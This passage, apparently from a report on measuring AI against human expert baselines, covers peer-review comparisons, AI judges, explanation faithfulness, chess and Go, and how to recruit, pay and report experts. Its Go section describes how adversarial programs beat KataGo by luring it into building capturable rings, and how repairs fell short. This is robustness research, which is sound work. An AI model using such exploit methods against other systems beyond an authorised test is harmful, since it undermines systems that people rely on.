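Authors know their own papers better than any editor, but studies that asked them to compare AI and human reviews found different results. Li describes one in which authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness. At the AI conference AAAI-26, which added an AI review to the human ones for nearly 23,000 papers, authors preferred the AI reviews in more categories than the human ones, but complained of the AI reviews' nitpicking, wordiness and weak judgment of the big picture. Authors also have a stake in the outcome, and Li concedes that they may favour whichever review requires less work from them.

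### Forty-five scientists check individual criticisms

Kim and colleagues took 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals for which the official reviews and the original manuscript were public. Forty-five scientists from matching fields, with access to the papers, spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews. They decided whether each criticism was correct, then whether a correct one was significant, and finally whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. A criticism that got the best rating on all three counted as "fully positive".

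The AI reviewers could read supplementary files and code, and could search the web. The team blocked the publishers' websites so that the models could not find the published paper or its reviews.

| Reviewer | Correct criticisms | Average significance of correct criticisms (0–2) | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 36.2% |
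| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 50.2% |

In the last column, only GPT-5.2's lead over the top-rated human was statistically significant. All three models were correct less often than the top-rated human, whereas King and Worthington found that people made about three times as many errors as Claude.

Part of this conflict comes from the choice of baseline. For each paper, a scientist rated the criticisms and then chose the top-rated human from up to three reviewers. That inflates the human score, because a reviewer can come first partly by luck or by sharing the scientist's opinions. The midpoint between the scores of the top-rated and lowest-rated humans is 85.7% correct, close to the AI models' scores. King and Worthington also tested a newer model, mostly on social science.

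The two studies also had different ways of finding errors. The scientists' most common written complaint about the AI reviewers was that they didn't know the norms of the field. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle-physics paper for leaving out details outsiders would need to reproduce the analysis. The scientist replied that researchers at CERN keep such details internally and that nobody expects a paper to include them. King and Worthington's audit would probably have accepted this criticism, since the details were missing. The audit should have caught another common mistake, in which a model overlooks something the paper contains. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 said an air-quality paper ignored a known bias in climate models, although the paper gave an equation to correct for it.

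The percentages in the last column also favour reviewers who make only their strongest points. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms and averaged 4.2, while human reviews averaged 8.8. The cap limited the number of useful points the AI could make but may have raised its percentage, though Kim and colleagues regard it as a handicap. The top-rated humans received 544 fully positive ratings and GPT-5.2 received 259, so an author would have got about twice as many excellent criticisms from the best human, along with more weak ones.

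When the scientists judged whole reviews, they thought GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human on 48.6% of papers. This result is much closer than the editors' 26 out of 30, and it probably reflects more fairly how AI models compared with a paper's best reviewer at the time. It is weaker evidence about Claude Opus 4.8, which came later.

AI reviewers can add useful criticisms even to a panel of good human reviewers. About a quarter of the AI criticisms appeared in no human review, and 82% of those were correct. Several scientists praised the models for reading a paper's code, and one said they seldom do this themselves because it takes too long. Replacing the whole panel with AI would lose many of the criticisms that humans make. Three AI reviewers together commented on 83% of the parts of the papers that the human reviewers commented on, but made only 46% of the same criticisms.

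### Measuring an AI judge's mistakes

Kim and colleagues needed an AI judge too, because finding which criticisms overlapped meant comparing 65,704 pairs. But they first labelled 164 pairs by hand and measured how often GPT-5.4 was wrong. It recognised 87.1% of the true matches (its sensitivity) and 96.8% of the non-matches (its specificity). With these two figures, researchers can correct the judge's total:

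true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge marks 6% of pairs as matches, the corrected rate is (0.06 + 0.968 − 1)/(0.871 + 0.968 − 1), or about 3.3%. Slightly more than half of the marked matches would be wrong. The correction works only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on AI and human reviews, and if people can label the sample reliably. It is easier to label reliably whether two criticisms make the same point than which review is better.

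Agreement with experts can make an AI judge look better than it is. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the scientists on whether a criticism was correct 87.9% of the time, while two scientists agreed with each other 85.8% of the time. But the scientists' kappa was only 0.28, which implies that they called roughly 89% of these criticisms correct. A program that approved every criticism would have agreed with them about as often as Claude did, while identifying none of the incorrect ones. To show that an AI judge can replace the scientists on this task, researchers would need to report how many of the incorrect criticisms it finds.

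### Human ratings as a noisy reference

Another approach compares AI ratings directly with experts' ratings, without asking anyone which is better. The Unjournal pays experts to evaluate influential working papers in economics and social science. It publishes the evaluations even when they are highly critical, according to the project site *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research*. In *Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 Pro and the paid experts write critiques of the same papers and rate them on seven criteria, giving each rating as a percentile with an uncertainty interval. An earlier version compared six models with the experts.

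Klotzbücher and colleagues treat the human ratings as a high-quality but noisy reference, not as the truth. They have good reason to, because peer reviewers often disagree. Kim and colleagues cite two experiments at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in which separate committees reviewed the same submissions. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

Noise in an expert's ratings limits how closely even a perfect system can agree with them. Suppose each expert's rating is the paper's true quality plus an independent error, and two experts' ratings have a correlation of 0.5. A system that knew the true quality would then have a correlation of √0.5, or 0.71, with a single expert. With the average of two experts, it would reach √(2 × 0.5/1.5), or 0.82. A model that has a correlation of 0.6 with a single expert would look mediocre to a reader who assumed the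 maximum was 1, but it is quite good when the maximum is 0.71.

The Unjournal design avoids the problem of a biased judge, but it can't show that a model is better than the experts, because either side could be right when GPT-5 Pro disagrees with them about a paper. The uncertainty intervals help a little by separating confident disagreements from cases in which both sides were very unsure.

### Explanations that help people decide

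People also read AI explanations to decide whether to accept an AI system's answer. An explanation may not improve that decision, even if every statement in it is accurate and experts prefer it, as doctors did with o1-preview's clinical reasoning. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured readers' decisions in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*.

They gave 80 university students ten logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools, and paid them for each correct answer. Everyone saw ChatGPT-5's answers. The researchers had picked questions so that six of these answers were right and four were wrong. They divided the students into four groups of 20:

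| Shown with the AI's answer | Students' accuracy | Chose the AI's answer when it was right | Chose the right answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| AI's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| AI's probability for each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

A student who copied every AI answer would have scored 60%. Only the group with AI explanations beat that.

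Students with the AI's explanations led those with expert explanations by 17 points. About 12.5 points came from accepting more of the AI's right answers (0.6 × 20.9), and 4.5 from correcting more of its wrong ones (0.4 × 11.3). If the AI's explanations had merely been persuasive, students would have accepted more right answers but corrected fewer wrong ones. They did more of both, so the explanations probably helped them follow the logic. Even so, they failed to correct more than half of the AI's wrong answers.

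The last column of the table depends on only four questions, and explanations of other wrong answers might be more convincing. The expert baseline is also weaker than it looks, because Cohen and colleagues took the expert explanations from an earlier study. No expert was writing for these students or trying to beat ChatGPT-5. The experiment had no group without AI, so it doesn't show how much the AI's answers helped.

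The same team got a different result with abstract visual puzzles. Twenty-seven students answered 37.0% correctly on their own and 49.8% after seeing an AI system's answer. After they also saw an explanation, in words or as a heatmap, accuracy was 48.8%. Yet their confidence rose only after the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale. Words may be better for explaining verbal logic than for explaining shapes, but the AI systems and the quality of the explanations also differed between the experiments.

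Nobody has done a comparable test for peer review. King and Worthington did not measure whether Claude's reviews led to better papers, and Li found no study of how AI reviews affect a normal review cycle, in which authors have to answer every point. Li has seen an AI system produce more than 30 points on one paper. Such a list could be accurate and win a side-by-side comparison, but the author could still spend weeks on minor matters. Researchers could test this by randomly giving authors a human or an AI review, recording how long the revisions take, and having specialists compare the revised papers without knowing which kind of review each one received.

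### Explanations that reflect how the system reached its answer

An explanation can meet all these standards without describing how the system reached its answer. For example, a model might choose option C on a law question because C was often correct in its training data, and then write a flawless argument for C. A law professor would give the argument full marks, and a student who read it would answer correctly. The student might then trust the model on the next question, where it picks C for the same reason and is wrong.

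This matters little in peer review, since an author can check a criticism against the paper no matter how the reviewer came up with it. It matters much more if people use an explanation to predict what the system will do in other cases.

Comparison with experts can't test whether an AI's explanation reflects how it reached its verdict, because experts explain the problem and can't see the model's calculations. *Show, Don't TELL* (Creo and Ranganath, 2026) describes TELL, a program that detects AI-written text and annotates the passages that gave it away. Its notes beat those of human annotators 72.3% of the time on average. The notes were compared on concreteness, falsifiability, coherence, plausibility and grounding, and a note can satisfy all five criteria even if it had no influence on TELL's verdict.

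Creo and Ranganath warn that methods that score first and explain afterwards can easily give unfaithful explanations, and they designed TELL to produce its notes as part of reaching a verdict. During training, however, they sometimes told the model whether a person or an AI had written the text, so that it could learn what good notes look like. This also trained it to justify a verdict it already had. The win rate against human annotators can't show whether it does this with new texts.

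To find out, researchers have to experiment on the system, for instance by changing a detail that the explanation mentions and seeing whether the answer changes. The heatmaps in the puzzle experiments came from such a test, in which researchers covered one small square of an image at a time and recorded how much the model's score for its chosen answer changed. The heatmap shows what influenced the score, although a partly covered puzzle is an unusual input. But in a second puzzle experiment, with 100 students, those who saw the heatmaps did not do significantly better than those who saw only the AI's answer. A heatmap shows a student which shapes affected the model's score, but the student still has to work out the rule that connects them.

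## Chess and Go after machines passed the best players

Chess programs have been stronger than any person for about two decades, so chess has a long record of what happens to an expert baseline after machines surpass the experts. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. In Go, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one in 2016. People can still measure progress in both games by having machines play each other. But in Go, researchers found a strategy that beats one of the strongest programs yet loses to beginners, which makes it harder to say what "superhuman" means.

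### When grandmasters can no longer grade the moves

In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, Manheim uses chess as a warning for other fields. Around 1970, the program Mac Hack VI could win some tournaments but was much weaker than a grandmaster, a player with the highest title in chess. Manheim argues that grandmasters could have measured progress by grading programs' moves, and that these grades would have ranked the programs correctly for decades. By the late 1990s the grades would have become unreliable, because the moves grandmasters preferred were not always the ones that won. Ten years later, all the chess programs were better than the best people, and the grades would have been meaningless.

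*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes a move that a human grader might mark down. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, is playing White, with its queen and rooks ready to attack a weakened king. Most players would capture with a rook, but AlphaZero moves its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board. This is the only plan that keeps White's advantage, even though it looks like a waste of a good attack.

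In chess, the players can settle an argument about a move by playing on. Manheim worries more about work that can't be tested this way. A patient's later history can show that a system was right about a cancer that doctors missed, as it did for the Mayo Clinic's model, but treatments are harder to check. If doctors reject a prescription because it looks wrong, the patient never takes it and nobody learns whether it would have worked. A randomised trial could test the treatment, but doctors would first have to agree to give patients something they believe is a mistake.

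Manheim accepts that some other fields have their own checks, such as proofs in mathematics and accident rates for self-driving cars. But even these checks can leave part of a system's ability unmeasured. For example, self-driving cars keep to the speed limit, so their accident record doesn't show whether they would still be safer than people at much higher speeds.

### Ranking machines that beat everyone

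Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, which depend only on the results of games. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, the formula predicts

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. Players with equal ratings expect 0.5 each. A 400-point lead gives 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. After a game, a player's rating goes up if they did better than the formula predicted and down if they did worse.

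Suppose engine A is 400 points above the human champion, engine B is 400 above A, and engine C is 400 above B. The champion can expect about one point in every 1,000 games against C. If C beat the champion 100–0, the result would show that C's lead was more than about 600 points, but not whether it was 800 or 1,200. A 100-game match between B and C would show which is better, because C should win by about 91 to 9. Manheim points out that people know from games between machines that engines did not become far better than the best grandmasters until around a decade after Deep Blue.

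The link between the machines' ratings and the human scale is much weaker. Adding 200 points to every engine's rating wouldn't change any prediction for games between engines, so only games against people can place the engines on the human scale. If an engine scores 18 out of 20 against the champion, the formula puts it about 380 points ahead. With a score of 17 the lead would be about 300 points, and with 19 it would be about 510. A different score in that match would also shift the rating of every engine that depends on it by the same amount.

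In Go, some estimates have relied on even fewer serious games. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that a program they had built played at the level of top humans. They compared it with another program and with players on a public server, and it won two of three games against professionals. Two wins out of three are compatible with a true win rate from 9% to 99%. Servers provide more games, but Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) warn in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that people concentrate less there than in tournaments, some may cheat by using AI, and people can learn how a program plays while the program stays the same.

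A handicap can make games between people and machines informative again. In July 2026 Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo, a leading Go program, starting each with two extra stones. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, values this head start at about 17 points. Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns.

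Shin lost the first game badly, then won the other two by 4.5 and 11.5 points. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) cites Korean coverage saying that KataGo had won overwhelmingly against other professionals given the same handicap. KataGo would probably have won an even match 3–0, which would have shown little about the size of the gap. The handicap match suggests that two stones roughly make up the difference between the best human with plenty of time and KataGo with very little, although three games are too few for a precise estimate.

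### A strategy that beats KataGo and loses to beginners

Elo ratings put every player on a single scale, which implies that anyone who regularly beats a strong player is even stronger. Wang and colleagues found a clear exception when they trained a second program, the adversary, purely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary played about a million games and could consult KataGo's neural network to predict its replies. Training it took 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

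An earlier adversary had won by getting KataGo to pass too soon, which ended the game under the computer rules in use. A ban on early passing defeated this method in all 1,000 test games. The team then trained a new adversary against KataGo with the ban in place, and it exploited a deeper weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is typically above 99% for most of the game, and often doesn't fall until one move before the capture.

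The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo's search visited 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. KataGo lost less often with more search, but it still lost 72% of 50 games at ten million positions per move, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

Yet the adversary plays poor Go. The researchers' page *Human games* reports that Tony Wang, a novice on the team, beat it convincingly. The adversary chose its moves as if Wang were a version of KataGo, which may have weakened its play. Even so, Elo ratings cannot describe these results. The adversary's 97.3% score against KataGo would put it about 620 points above KataGo, so a novice who regularly beat it would have to be rated higher still, far above the professionals KataGo beats.

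People can also use the strategy. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur and the team's Go expert, learned it by studying the adversary's games. Without computer help, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and also won after giving it a nine-stone head start. Shin, playing ordinary Go, needed a two-stone head start to beat KataGo. Pelrine and Shin played different versions of KataGo with different settings, but that can't plausibly account for a difference of eleven stones.

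KataGo probably learned little about these rings because they rarely came up in the games it played against itself during training. A commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* estimates that large, vulnerable ones arise naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games.

### Three attempts at a repair

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the attack was already under way. This seemed to work, since by May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new version that searched only 32 positions per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the repaired program, it won 47% of games even when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. Testing only the known attack would have missed this remaining weakness.

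Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of this repair and tried two others. In one, they alternately trained an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced the type of neural network that KataGo uses, in case it was the cause. They trained new attackers against each repaired program:

| Program | Attacker's win rate | Positions searched per move |
|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo | 82% | 1,000,000 |
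| KataGo after training on attack positions (May 2024) | 56% | 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| New program with a different type of network | 78% | 65,536 |

The two kinds of extra training helped, since the programs that received them lost less often than the original did even when it searched far more. Changing the network made little apparent difference. All the attackers in the table still won by capturing rings, though the shape of the ring and the stones inside it varied. People find these variations about equally easy to defend against, but what the programs learned from one variation did not carry over to another. Another attacker used a different trick, which leads KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason. It won 91% of games against a December 2023 version that searched 512 positions per move.

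These experiments ended with the May 2024 version, so they don't show how well KataGo resists such attacks today. The attacks took fairly little computing. The attacker in the third row used 26% as much as the defender.

### Average strength or worst-case strength?

David Wu, who first developed KataGo, told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". Adam Gleave, one of the researchers behind the attack, now calls them "typically superhuman". *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues that a program can't be superhuman if strong human players can beat it.

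A system's average strength matters most when nobody is trying to make it fail, as when a player uses KataGo to study ordinary games. A bank that uses AI to detect fraud should care more about the worst case, because criminals look for weaknesses and share them. An average can hide a weakness while few people know about it. If KataGo wins 99% of its games against ordinary opponents but only 3% against people who know its weakness, and 1% of opponents know it, KataGo still wins 98% overall.

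The attack also tested KataGo in a way that nobody could test a person. No one can play a million games against a professional, and a professional who lost a large ring of stones once would watch for it in later games. The results show that a fixed program can keep making the same mistake until someone retrains it, but they don't show that people have no comparable blind spots.

To account for this, Tseng and colleagues propose the standard that a program should not make game-losing blunders that a human would avoid. Weak players can help apply it. A beginner can't tell which of KataGo's good moves is best, but can quickly learn to see that a ring of stones is in danger.

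### Teaching grandmasters something new

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reported that many human chess concepts can be recovered from the program's network, although it was trained without human games. Schut and colleagues later looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people lack and tested whether grandmasters could learn them.

AlphaZero represents each position as a long list of numbers. The researchers defined a concept as a vector v that gives each of those numbers a weight. They took the line of play that AlphaZero chose and a worse line that it had considered, and looked for the simplest vector that scored the chosen line at least as high at every step:

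minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the network's numbers at step t of the better and worse lines, respectively. The quantity ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and minimising it pushes most weights to zero. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

To find advanced concepts, the team used positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. It then applied two filters. A concept had to be teachable to a weaker machine, so the team trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on example positions and tested it on new ones, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. The concept also had to be easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's games than from human games, which removed 27.1% of the rest. Fewer than 2% of the candidates passed both filters.

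Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of the remaining concepts. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and last stages at random. They never named or described the concepts to the grandmasters.

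| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king, then retreated it to the same square. Because of that weakness, White could give up the queen, worth nine points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop, together worth six, and still have the better position. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before studying AlphaZero's solutions. Afterwards, the grandmaster solved two of four new ones.

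Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because the published pattern of gains and losses implies at least 0.3 if the 13 concepts are treated as independent. The gain would probably still be statistically significant, but by a much smaller margin.

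The cause of the improvement is less certain. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the solutions may simply have prompted the grandmasters to look for strange moves. The experiment with the weaker machine controlled for this kind of general learning by training a version on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but the grandmaster experiment had no such control. A follow-up could show half the grandmasters solutions to puzzles on unrelated concepts and then give everyone the same final test.

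### Why this test works beyond human level

A teaching test compares experts' scores on new problems with their own earlier scores. The experts don't need to know enough to recognise a good explanation, as they would if they were grading one, so the method can work however far ahead the machine is, as long as the answers to the new problems don't depend on the experts' opinions.

The answers in this study came from AlphaZero, so the grandmasters may have become better at predicting AlphaZero rather than at playing chess. Strong engines could test this by playing on from both the old and the new choices. A business strategist learning from an AI system would have no such check, and might only be learning to make the same mistakes as the system.

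Failure to learn is also hard to interpret, because the teaching may have been poor or the idea may be beyond any human player. Debaters who practised against a more persuasive AI, for example, showed no clear improvement after eight hours of coaching. The chess study provides little evidence about the ideas that are hardest to teach, because its filters removed any that a weaker machine failed to learn. There may be many such ideas. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* that the early layers of another strong chess network represented human concepts with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers.

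Better results in real games would be stronger evidence of learning than puzzle scores, but collecting enough games takes a long time. A gain of 20 Elo points raises a player's expected score against a previously equal opponent from 50% to 52.9%. Researchers would need about 2,400 games to have an 80% chance of detecting that gain, assuming no draws.

Go players have had access to superhuman programs for about a decade, but *How Go players disempower themselves to AI* (2026) argues in an appendix that the players are not getting stronger. Ratings based on games between people can't test this claim, because if every player had improved by the same amount, their results against one another would not have changed. Regular matches against one old, unchanged version of a Go program would be a better test, provided that nobody exploited the known tendency of Go programs to misjudge ring-shaped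 groups of stones.

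## Choosing, paying and reporting experts: the cases compared

Studies comparing people with AI in eight fields, from translation to Go, differ in almost every choice that affects the human score. The table lists one study from each field, with a dash where information is missing.

| Study | People | Pay | Tools | Time | Judge | Who came out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation (Microsoft, 2018) | A translation agency | — | — | — | Crowd workers, then professional translators | Level for crowd workers; people for professionals reading whole articles |
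| Mathematics (FrontierMath, 2025) | About 40, in eight teams | $150 each, or team prizes of $400 to $1,000 | Internet and code, no generative AI | 4.5 hours for 23 problems | Answer key | About level |
| Software (METR, 2025) | Professionals, 563 attempts | Hourly, with bonuses for success and speed | Usual software, some AI tools banned | Up to 8 hours per task | Program | Unclear in 2025, AI by 2026 |
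| Diagnosis (Microsoft, 2025) | 21 generalist doctors | — | No references, search engines or AI | No limit; 12 minutes per case on average | AI model; doctors checked a sample | AI |
| Office work (GDPval, 2025) | Professionals in 44 occupations | Good, according to OpenAI | — | About 7 hours on average | People in the same occupation, blind | People in 2025, AI by 2026 |
| Persuasion (2025–26) | 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour plus bonuses | Advance research, no pasted text | Median of 14 minutes | Change in the listener's opinion | AI |
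| Peer review (Harvard, 2026) | Writers of 134 reviews | Good, with a chance of more work | Supplementary files | — | AI model; three editors judged a sample | AI |
| Go (KataGo, 2026) | Shin Jinseo, the top-ranked player | — | None | 5 hours per game | Rules of the game | Shin, 2–1, with two extra stones |

The conditions vary too much to treat the last column as a ranking of how far AI is ahead in each field. The other columns are more useful for planning a new baseline, because they record decisions that the planner will also have to make.

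### Choosing people to match the claim

An employer who wants to know whether software could take over routine work needs a sample of typical practitioners, including weak ones. A claim about specialist knowledge requires specialists who answer questions only in their own field. A claim that a system is better than every human requires the best people available, such as Shin. A claim about replacing a hospital department or a law firm requires a team working with its usual referrals and reviews.

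These standards can be far apart. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, has collected published human scores for many benchmarks. On MATH, a set of competition problems, its list includes a score of 40% from a computer science PhD student and 90% from a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Each standard is a single person's score, and a model that scored 65% would be above one and below the other.

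Recruiting a new group with similar credentials can also change the score. On GPQA Diamond, the experts who checked the questions scored 81.2%, while PhD-level experts recruited by OpenAI scored 69.7%. A question could enter Diamond only if at least one of its two checkers had answered it correctly, so this selection rule probably accounts for part of the 11.5-point drop.

Credentials are an easy first filter, and a doctor's or accountant's licence guarantees some minimum competence. But they predict performance poorly when the test differs from the job, as it did for canvassers who normally talk to people but had to type instead. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) used a filter closer to the task, which was ranking AI agents' attempts to reproduce published experiments. It gave preference to PhD students and graduates who had published at a leading machine-learning conference.

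A short trial is closer still. Evaluators can pay thirty candidates $100 each to spend an hour on a sample task, for a total of $3,000, and keep the best ten. They should then score those ten on new tasks, as the persuasion researchers did with their tournament winners. This method doesn't suit claims about typical practitioners, because it removes the weaker ones.

### Tools, limits and the combined score

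Baseliners should have the tools they normally work with, or the evaluators should state which ones they withheld. In Microsoft's later study, access to references raised doctors' accuracy from 22% to 36%. AI assistants make the rule harder to apply because they are now normal tools in programming and many other jobs. Allowing them means the score measures people and AI together, but banning them means testing people in conditions that many of them no longer work in.

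*TasteVal* avoids part of this problem by separating the design of experiments from the coding. The same AI programmer, Claude Opus 4.8, carries out all the experiments without being told whether its instructions come from a person or a model. This works because the benchmark tests the choice of experiments, but the same approach would not work for a test of programming.

Experts and models given the same limits on time and computing can still differ greatly in cost. *TasteVal* allowed each attempt up to 120 hours and 40 hours of computing on one high-end processor. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, cost about a thirtieth as much per run as an expert. A company could therefore run the model about 30 times for the price of one expert's attempt and keep the best result, if it had a way to score them. Whether people and models should get equal time, computing or money depends on which of these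 is in short supply for whoever uses the comparison.

Evaluators should decide how to combine the human scores before seeing them. With a best-attempt baseline like the one in *TasteVal*, adding a third person to a task raises the standard for the model, even if that person is no better than the others. If results follow a normal distribution, the best of two attempts is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of three is 0.85 above it.

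Opus 5.5's result is an average of six runs per task, which makes the comparison harder for the model, but it still outperformed the experts. The experts needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing as the model to reach the same score (interval 1.15 to 4.37).

Choosing the baseline after seeing the results would let evaluators choose their headline. The peer-review data of Kim and colleagues could support the headline that AI beats human reviewers if the baseline is the lowest-rated human, or that AI roughly matches them if the baseline is the top-rated human.

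### The fee and the bonus

The fee determines who accepts the work, and the bonus affects how hard they try. A fee well below what experts earn elsewhere will mostly attract people with few other offers, and a bonus can't make up for skills they lack. A high fee attracts better candidates, but if they are paid the same for a careless answer, their only reason to take care is pride or reputation.

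*Incentive-Tuning* (2026) reviewed how researchers pay participants in studies of people making decisions with AI. Of 88 papers, 47 mentioned both base pay and a bonus, and 41 mentioned only base pay. The researchers usually did not explain how they had set the rate.

A bonus for success encourages effort on tasks people expect to finish, but it can also lead them to abandon the others, as METR's did. Bonuses for reaching a certain score have a similar weakness. In an invented example in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, experts earn $200 an hour plus $50 for a score above 60%, $100 above 70% or $200 above 80%. An expert who expects to score 75% and sees no way to reach 80% has no financial reason to try for one more correct answer. The bonus is also small compared with the fee, which comes to $1,600 if the expert uses all eight hours.

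A speed bonus needs a check on quality. In *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a benchmark of office-software tasks, a senior expert checks the work of two people on the same task. Anyone whose work needs revision gets no points towards the daily bonus. If only one person's work passes, that person gets 1.5 points. If both pass, the faster person can get 2 points and the slower person 1.

Workers may still earn more points by rushing under this scheme. Suppose a worker's partner always passes. A careful worker who passes 95% of the time and is faster half the time averages 0.95 × 1.5, or about 1.43 points. A worker who rushes and is faster 80% of the time averages 1.8 points per pass, and so earns more unless they fail more than about 21% of the time. Time spent on revisions makes rushing less attractive. The scheme has one advantage over METR's for measuring human time, because people revise faulty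 work instead of leaving only a failed attempt.

A prize for beating the AI system gives people little reason to try if the system is much stronger. A 2% chance of winning $500, for example, is worth only $10 on average. Such a prize also encourages risky tactics, which can lower the human average, because a narrow loss pays no more than a bad one. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a version of the persuasion paper, describes a better incentive, in which debaters' bonuses rose in proportion to their effect relative to the AI's.

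Some bonuses mainly keep people from leaving. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* paid its expert judges £150 per task, with a £125 bonus after the fifth task and another after the eighth. The bonuses didn't depend on accuracy, but the judges had to justify every ranking in writing, which makes careless work easier to spot.

When work has no objective score, experts need another kind of incentive. The reviewers studied by King and Worthington, for example, had the prospect of further paid assignments. This rewards qualities that a formula would miss, provided that whoever hires the reviewers can recognise a good review.

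### What a baseline costs

Suppose a benchmark has 50 tasks, three experts attempt each one, each attempt takes four hours, and the experts earn $100 an hour. Their fees total 50 × 3 × 4 × $100, or $60,000, before recruitment and checking. On GDPval, assessing a deliverable took about 27% as long as producing one. At that ratio and the same hourly pay, checking each attempt once would add about $16,000.

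The fees grow in direct proportion to task length:

| Hours per attempt | Fees for 50 tasks with three experts each |
|---|---|
| 1 | $15,000 |
| 4 | $60,000 |
| 8 | $120,000 |
| 32 | $480,000 |

The last figure assumes that every attempt produces a usable result. With failures and overheads included, 32-hour baselines could cost more than a million dollars, even with only two successes per task.

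A few long tasks can take up most of the budget even when the average task length is modest. Forty one-hour tasks and ten 16-hour tasks also average four hours and again cost $60,000, but $48,000 of that goes to the ten long tasks. Dropping half of the short tasks would save $6,000, while dropping half of the long ones would save $24,000, but the comparison with the strongest systems often depends on the long tasks.

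For a large benchmark, measuring a random sample of tasks is often a better use of money than measuring them all. With 500 four-hour tasks, three attempts at each would cost $600,000. Suppose people succeed 60% of the time on average, and their success rate varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. If a different person makes each attempt, the approximate standard errors of the human average are:

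| Plan | Fees | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 tasks, three attempts each | $600,000 | 1 point |
| 50 random tasks, three attempts each | $60,000 | 5 points |
| 150 random tasks, one attempt each | $60,000 | 4 points |

Either of the cheaper plans is enough to show that a model scoring 95% is ahead, but only the expensive plan could show a convincing difference for a model scoring 64%. For the same money, one attempt at each of 150 tasks gives a better estimate of the average than three attempts at each of 50, because it covers more of the variation between tasks. But with only one attempt per task, you can't measure how much experts differ on the same task or calculate a majority vote or a best-of-three score.

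A sample also has to represent the whole benchmark. Evaluators can draw tasks at random within each level of difficulty, with enough at each level that a few problems don't determine the result. Three Tier 2 problems did so when Epoch reweighted the FrontierMath competition. The model's score for the comparison should come from the same tasks, so that an unusually easy sample raises both the human and model scores. Sampling is less suitable when every task needs its own human result, such as a working time for METR's scale or a finished product for GDPval's pairwise comparisons.

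### What the evaluators should report

The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* has 28 criteria for the reports that AI developers publish about their models, each worth one point, half a point or nothing. For full marks on a human baseline, a developer has to report:

- how many people took part, their qualifications and how the evaluators recruited them
- their scores, with a measure of uncertainty, and any differences between the human and AI tests
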